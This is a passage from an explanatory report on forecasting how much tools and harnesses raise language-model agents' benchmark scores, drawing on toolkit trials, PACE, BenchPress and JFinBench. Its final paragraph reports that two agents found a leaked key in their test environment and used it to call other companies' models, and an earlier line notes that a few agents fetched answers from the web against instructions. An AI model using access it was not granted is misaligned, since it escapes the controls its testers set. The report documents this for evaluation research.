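where *E* is the program's error and *B* is the average error of two simple models. A score of 50 therefore means that the program halves the baseline error. In the main runs, GPT-6 Astra averaged 43.0 and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 30.8.

The researchers then tried seven toolkits in 15 trials, each comparing an agent that had a toolkit with the same agent without it. The toolkits included a predictive-maintenance guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the tsfresh library, which extracts features from signals, and NASA's ProgPy software for predicting failures. The table gives the change in score for each trial.

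| Toolkit | Datasets | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS guide | 24 | −2.4, −0.8, −0.8 | −3.2 | |
| tsfresh | 24 | +1.2 | −4.8 | |
| Predictive-maintenance server | 9 | −1.0 | +3.1 | |
| PyOD anomaly detection | 4 | +2.2 | −2.3 | |
| ProgPy | 15 | −0.9 | +1.2 | |
| Researchers' feature components | 24 | +1.7 | | −2.8 |
| Feature components and validation tools | 24 | −0.7 | | |

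The average change was −0.7 points. Only Astra's loss of 4.8 points with tsfresh had a 95% interval that excluded zero. That is weak evidence of harm, because 15 independent trials of toolkits that had no effect would produce at least one such interval more than half the time.

The trials don't prove that the toolkits are useless. Many of the intervals are wide, and Luna's result with PyOD is compatible with anything from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 12.1. The trials also measured the value of supplying a toolkit to agents that already had a shell and internet access, and so could find and install similar software themselves.

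Astra also seems to have needed little specialised software. It rewrote its own designs to use standard packages, without neural networks or combinations of models. It scored 42.6 when following these simpler designs and 44.2 without a plan. When it had to plan without seeing any data, its score fell by 14.7 points. Most of its advantage came from fitting the method to the data, which a general toolkit couldn't do for it.

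Ready-made features did help less flexible software. AutoGluon and FLAML, which automatically search through standard machine-learning methods, scored 11.6 and 13.5 without generic signal features and 18.7 with them.

A shell doesn't make every specialist tool redundant, though. When Bellam gave Qwen3-32B a shell, adding the extra search tools raised its score by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 points in the original harness. With only the shell, the model found the relevant code less often, so the tools helped more. Part of their value came from a second model, which created the index for searching by meaning. Qwen3-32B is also much weaker than Astra, which might have searched the code well enough without the extra tools.

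A specialist tool is most likely to help when it gives the model information or a capability it can't easily get through the shell. IBM's reaction predictor and a laboratory robot fit that description better than another library of standard statistical methods.

### Needless calls and misleading results

Some tool calls add nothing. One of Toolformer's training examples came from an advertisement about a "fast train to success". The model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and retrieved an article about a song. The article had no useful connection to the advertisement, but the call still passed the filter for training examples.

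An unnecessary tool can also interfere with an answer the model could have given unaided. According to Bellam, *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi et al., 2026) found that such tools lower the rate at which models answer. The effect did not follow model size, so a larger model may not solve the problem.

Bellam tested whether bad output does harm by running a control in which the tools looked normal but returned unrelated code from the same project. Compared with basic search alone, Qwen3-1.7B scored 2.0 points lower and Gemma 4 E2B scored 4.4 points lower, while most of the other models scored about the same. A retrieved paragraph about the right subject can be more misleading than random code, which is fairly easy to ignore. This may explain why GPT-3's accuracy fell by about half when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer.

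Even a strong model can do worse when it is told to rely on outside help. Chen and colleagues gave Astra plans based on Luna's solutions and told it to depart from them only where they conflicted with the task. Astra's score fell from 44.2 to 31.5, close to Luna's own. On 16 of the 44 test splits that allowed a useful comparison, its predictions were identical to Luna's, although it had written the code from scratch. Astra could build better predictors than these, but the instructions largely prevented it from replacing a poor plan.

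A good plan can also be too difficult for a weaker model to carry out. With Astra's plans, Qwen3.6 delivered a working program in 32% of runs, compared with 57% without a plan. Simplifying the plans did not help. On tasks where Qwen3.6 succeeded both with and without Astra's plans, its scores were about the same either way.

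## Predicting tool uplift from tests without tools

Test results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model. The first column contains the models' scores on a set of tasks without tools, and each of the other columns contains their scores on the same tasks with a particular toolset. Most of the table is empty because testing agents is expensive. How hard it is to predict a missing score depends on which other scores the tester has.

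If a new model gets a toolset that other models have already used, the tester can see how much the toolset added for models with similar no-tools scores. It is harder to predict the uplift from a new toolset for a familiar model, because no model has a score with that toolset. The tester can get some idea from the model's other scores of how well it uses tools in general, but not of whether this toolset contains anything the model needs. In the machine-health trials, for example, seven toolkits that looked relevant lowered the agents' scores by 0.7 points on average. If both the model and the toolset are new, the tester has no with-tools scores for either one.

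Predicting which models will score highest with tools is also different from predicting which will gain most from them. If no-tools scores ranged from 10% to 70% and a toolset added a random 15 to 25 points to each model, the no-tools scores would predict the ranking with tools almost perfectly but would not predict which models gain most.

If the tester already has a model's no-tools score, an error of four points in the predicted with-tools score is also a four-point error in the predicted uplift. That error is small next to a score of 80%, but it could be as large as the uplift itself.

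### A few numbers for each model

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few scores can predict many more. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues based a forecasting method on this pattern, called *observational scaling laws*. They found the weighted combination of standard benchmark scores that best captured the differences between models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that this combination explained around 80% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues used it and two further combinations to predict scores on other tasks, with a separate predictor fitted for each task.

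Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied a similar idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, some of which require tools. They found only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores in public sources. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest with a sum on a rescaled log-odds scale:

predicted score = overall level + model's strength + benchmark's ease + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

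The two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. BenchPress ranked two models correctly on a benchmark about 84% of the time, and 92% when their true scores were at least five points apart.

They also tested it on 27 models, using only older models to fit the method. With five of a new model's scores, the median error was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. These figures understate the error, because the scores supplied to the method count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 21 known scores and the method is given ten of them, the median error is the smallest of the 11 real errors.

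BenchPress can predict a with-tools score, but it isn't designed to predict uplift. Zeng and Papailiopoulos generally keep one column for each family of benchmarks, so a model's scores on the same questions with and without tools would normally share a column. The known scores BenchPress uses for a new model can also include with-tools scores, in which case the prediction isn't based only on tests without tools.

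### PACE

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) examines whether cheap tests can replace agentic benchmarks. It uses scores for 14 models on four such benchmarks: GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, both described earlier; SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds software problems that include images; and SWT-Bench, which requires the agent to write tests that expose a bug. Every model used the same harness, OpenHands, so *PACE* covers the case of a new model with a known toolset.

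For each agentic benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions from a pool of nearly 60,000, which comes from 19 cheaper benchmarks. It favours questions on which the models' results follow the same order as their agentic scores. It then predicts the agentic score as a weighted sum:

predicted score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

Here *x*₁ is the model's result on the first question and *w*₁ is that question's weight. To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

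| Agentic benchmark | Mean error in points | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84% |

Whether an average error of 3.8 points is good depends on how widely the scores vary. If all 14 models scored between 70% and 76%, a tester could guess 73% for each and never miss by more than three points.

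The linear correlation *r* limits how far PACE can improve on guessing the average. If σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, then

root-mean-square error of the predictions ≥ σ√(1 − *r*²)

Guessing the average of the 14 scores gives an error of σ. On SWE-bench Verified, where *r* is 0.61, PACE's error must be at least 79% of σ, so it removes at most about a fifth of the error, although its error in points is the smallest of the four benchmarks. On the other three, it removes at most 37% to 40%. Song and colleagues mainly compare PACE with running a random sample of the agentic tasks, which costs roughly 100 times as much for the same accuracy.

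PACE also needs other models' agentic scores to choose its questions and weights, so someone must already have tested those models with the same tools. Some of its questions also involve tool use. The pool includes 5,343 items from a function-calling benchmark, and PACE selects between 7 and 12 of them in each set of 100 questions it uses to predict scores on GAIA and the two SWE-bench tests.

The selected questions needn't resemble the agentic task. For SWE-bench Verified, whose problems contain only text, 65 of the 100 selected questions involve images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models most sharply. With so few models and so many questions, some will also match the models' order by chance. Either way, the prediction relies on abilities that happen to be correlated in current models. A developer could train a new model to read images well without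 improving its programming, and PACE might then overrate it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used for calibration, and recommend updating the calibration set periodically.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the scores of models that did not yet exist. They first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that ability:

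ability = *a* + *b* × date

score = σ(*c* + *d* × ability)

In these equations, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They measured ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

They forecast that in January 2026 leading models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with the best one. Their simple harness provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and allowed up to 50 messages. They made two forecasts because the harness mattered so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the problems in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

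Pimpale and colleagues chose the method after testing it on past scores for 38 models. Predictions from release date and chat ratings had a typical error of about 9.5 points, and a version that used benchmark scores in place of the ratings did slightly better. But all six benchmarks in this test measured models without tools, so the test supports the general approach but doesn't show how accurately it predicts agents' scores. To make the agent forecasts, they still had to run 17 models with tools and fit a new curve to the results.

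SWE-bench Verified was a poor test of the higher forecast. The curve assumes that a good enough agent can reach 100%, but OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 82 of the 500 problems. An agent that solved only the others would score about 84%, below the forecast 87%. An agent could score higher by remembering published fixes, but that would not confirm the forecast of its ability.

The lower forecast applies to one particular harness. Checking it would require running that harness, with the same message limit, on a leading model from January 2026, because a leaderboard score from another harness would not measure the same thing.

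### Twelve models with and without tools

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) reports scores for 12 recent models on the same questions with and without tools, so its results show how well a model's score without tools predicts its score with them. The benchmark has 321 questions from six Japanese exams held in 2026 on subjects such as accounting, tax and banking. Models answered each question in a single request when tested without tools, and could use a command line and the web over many turns when tested with them.

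Each model used two or three harnesses, and the table gives its best result. All scores are averages over three runs. Sugiura and colleagues told the agents not to look up answer keys, and gave no credit when an agent had received an answer from the web. This happened in only 8 of 11,556 attempts with Terminus-2, the harness that all the models used.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Uplift in points | Error reduction | Odds ratio |
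|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 | 14% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 | 58% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 94.2% | 5.4 | 48% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 | 57% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9% | 91.0% | 11.1 | 55% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 73.1% | 91.5% | 18.4 | 68% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5% | 85.9% | 23.4 | 62% | 3.7 |
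| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1% | 86.3% | 24.2 | 64% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 74.7% | 15.6 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2% | 75.1% | 16.9 | 40% | 2.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 29.9 | 71% | 5.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9% | 75.8% | 24.9 | 51% | 3.0 |

The rankings with and without tools are similar, with a correlation of 0.87. The no-tools scores put 56 of the 66 pairs of models (85%) in the same order as the with-tools scores. PACE achieved about the same share on its benchmarks, though here both tests used the same questions.

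The agreement comes mostly from the large differences between strong and weak models. Among the six models that scored between 50% and 63% without tools, the rank correlation is only 0.03. Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 4 and GLM 5.3 Flash scored nearly the same without tools, but with tools GLM 5.3 Flash scored more than 12 points higher than the other two.

A forecast's average error can be misleading because it can hide large errors for individual models. Predicting each model's with-tools score from a straight line fitted to the other 11 models' scores gives a mean error of 3.4 points, compared with 7.1 points for guessing the average of the other 11. But the line is off by about seven or eight points for three models. It predicts about 83% for Kimi K2.6, which scored 74.7%, about 82% for Mistral Large 4, which scored 75.1%, and about 80% for GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored 87.6%.

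Models with lower no-tools scores gained more points from tools, with a correlation of −0.89 between score and uplift. Much of this pattern comes from the ceiling at 100%, since Claude Fable 5, for example, could gain at most 4.2 points. The no-tools score has a correlation of only −0.20 with error reduction and −0.46 with the odds ratio, and chance could easily produce either with 12 models.

Claude Fable 5's small uplift is also imprecise. The benchmark gives each exam equal weight, and one exam has only 24 questions. One more correct answer on that exam in every run would raise the overall score by 0.7 points, which is more than the model gained from tools.

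### Different failures behind the same score

Tools can fix some kinds of failure more easily than others, and a score from a test without tools doesn't distinguish between these kinds. One accounting question depended on rules that the Japanese government had amended in March 2026. Claude Fable 5 got it wrong in all three runs without tools because it applied the old rules. With tools, it downloaded the current rules from the government's legal database and answered correctly every time. A web search would have helped less if the model had known the rules but reasoned badly from them.

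Sugiura and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify the models' failures without tools. The most common cause was missing knowledge, and pure calculation errors were rare. Five models also sometimes reasoned until they reached the limit of 131,072 tokens without giving an answer. Four of them, GLM 5.3 Flash, both MiMo models and Qwen3.8 Flash, had the largest uplifts. Working in several turns may have helped them finish, in which case part of their uplift came from the change of format. But the fifth model, Mistral Large 4, gained much less.

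A tester could use such a classification to make a better forecast:

predicted uplift = *n*₁*f*₁ + *n*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *n*₁ is the share of all questions that the model fails for one reason, such as missing knowledge, and *f*₁ is the share of those failures that the tools are likely to fix. Suppose two models each fail 40% of the questions. The first fails 30% because it lacks knowledge and 10% because it reasons badly, while the second fails 10% for lack of knowledge and 30% for bad reasoning. A search tool that fixes 80% of knowledge failures and no others would add 24 points to the first model's score and 8 to the second's. The tester would still need to estimate *f*₁ by running some models with the tool.

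### Scores of zero

A score of zero without tools is the least useful for predicting uplift. Suppose a task has three steps, and two models both need a tool to do the last one. One model gets each of the other steps right 90% of the time, and the other 10%. Without the tool, both models score zero. If the tool does the last step perfectly, their scores rise to 81% and 1%.

A score of zero is also imprecise on the log-odds scale that many of these methods use. On a small test, a model that scores zero could have a true success rate anywhere from zero to a few per cent. That range is narrow in percentage points but has no lower limit in log-odds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos raise scores of zero slightly before converting them, so the size of that adjustment partly determines how weak the model appears.

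Without tools, GPT-4o scored zero on both chemical naming and retrosynthesis, so its scores did not indicate that tools would raise one much further than the other. The accuracy of the retrosynthesis software would have been a better predictor.

When the model has to do more than pass the question to the tool, a tester can supply the result the tool would return and see whether the model completes the task. In the three-step example, this would distinguish the two models. It would not show whether they would call the tool at the right time or with the right input.

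### New combinations of model and harness

Sometimes a tester knows a model and a harness separately but has never tried them together. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether such a combination will solve a particular coding task. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their version gives the model and the harness separate abilities:

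probability of success = σ(model's ability + harness's ability − task's difficulty)

If the model's ability is 1, the harness's ability is 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 1.5, the two abilities add up to the difficulty and the agent has a 50% chance of success. A harness with an ability of 1.2 would raise this to 67%. The formula assumes that changing the harness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model.

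Ge and colleagues tested the formula on agents whose model and harness had each appeared in other combinations. They measured how often it gives a higher probability to a task the agent solved than to one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The formula scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Much of this comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since each task's average success rate, without any information about the agent, already scores 0.85 and 0.84.

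The method can't predict results for a model or harness missing from the data. It can use features of the tasks to make rough predictions for a new benchmark, but its scores there fell to between 0.67 and 0.74. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and harness abilities may stop combining so simply as developers train models for particular harnesses.

The JFinBench results contain exceptions. Replacing Terminus-2 with Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's harness for its own Kimi models, raised Kimi K3's score from 86.1% to 91.0%, which multiplied its odds of success by 1.6. The same change lowered Kimi K2.6's score from 70.4% to 43.9%, which multiplied its odds by 0.33. Switching from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent raised Kimi K3's score by 4.0 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 7.2, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

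The choice of harness also changes how much the three models with similar no-tools scores appear to gain:

| Model | No tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 43.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2% | 70.1% | 65.0% | 75.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% | not tested |

GLM 5.3 Flash beat Kimi K2.6 by 17.2 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.3 in mini-SWE-agent. In Kimi Code, Kimi K2.6 scored 15.2 points lower than it did without tools. Reporting only each model's score in its best harness hides such losses and makes tools look more reliably helpful than they were. Reporting scores this way has little effect on the overall ranking, though. The correlation with the no-tools ranking is 0.83 if every model uses Terminus-2 and 0.87 if every model uses mini-SWE-agent.

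Additions to the harness can also have different effects on models that score similarly without them. In the customer-service tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen solved 10.2% of the tasks without a plan and Kimi solved 11.6%. Prewritten plans raised Qwen's success rate by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Kimi's by 1.5, compared with shuffled text of the same length. Each estimate comes from fewer than 70 matched pairs of runs, and their 90% intervals overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

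Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a more specific test could predict which models benefit from an added final check. They measured how well six models detected failures and how much the check reduced the number of wrong results each model's agent reported as complete. The estimated relationship between the two was smaller than its standard error, so the test did not reliably predict the benefit.

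### Testing with the tools

Predictions from cheap tests are most useful when a full test will follow. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to compare versions of a model during training and choose which ones to run on an expensive agentic test. A wrong prediction at that stage may waste some money or cause the developer to overlook a good version.

Using a prediction in place of a safety test is riskier. Suppose a developer has to add safeguards to any model that scores at least 85% with tools on some dangerous task. If the scores followed the pattern in JFinBench, the straight line would predict about 80% for a model like GLM 5.3 Flash, but its actual score would be 87.6%. The developer would therefore omit the required safeguards.

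Testing the model with its tools avoids this mistake, and it doesn't always require a full benchmark. A complete run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues. They tried a cheaper *adaptive test*, which uses the agent's results so far to choose the next task. It mostly chooses tasks that the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, because a result that is almost certain in advance adds little information.

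Before any tasks were run, the formula's estimate of a new combination's ability was off by 0.79 on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, an error of that size could mean predicting 69%. The estimate was about as accurate as one from ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the agent's own results mattered more than the starting estimate, and the adaptive test was no better than random selection. At average prices, 40 tasks would cost $28 to $40. A test this small can still miss rare but serious abilities.

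Testing with only one harness can also be misleading. A tester who ran Kimi K2.6 only in Kimi Code would conclude that tools made it much worse, but a different harness raised its score by 15.6 points. The best result across harnesses is the relevant one for estimating what a skilled user could do with the model.

A tester who must rely on a prediction can leave a margin for error. The average error is a poor guide to how large that margin should be, because it includes strong models whose scores have little room to vary. In the straight-line forecast for JFinBench, a margin of 3.4 points would have been too small for GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored 8.1 points higher than predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each prediction a 90% interval, which is wider where the evidence is weaker. Neither method accounts for a better harness or tool built after the test.

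The agent may also find tools that the tester didn't intend to provide. In early JFinBench trials, which don't count towards the published scores, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left a key to other companies' models in the agents' environment. They had also left out an image that one tax question required. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 found the key, downloaded the exam paper and used two Gemini models to read the diagrams. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the key 59 times, including to ask other models to solve the question and check its calculations. The rules didn't explicitly forbid this, but both agents had more tools than Sugiura and colleagues had meant to test.
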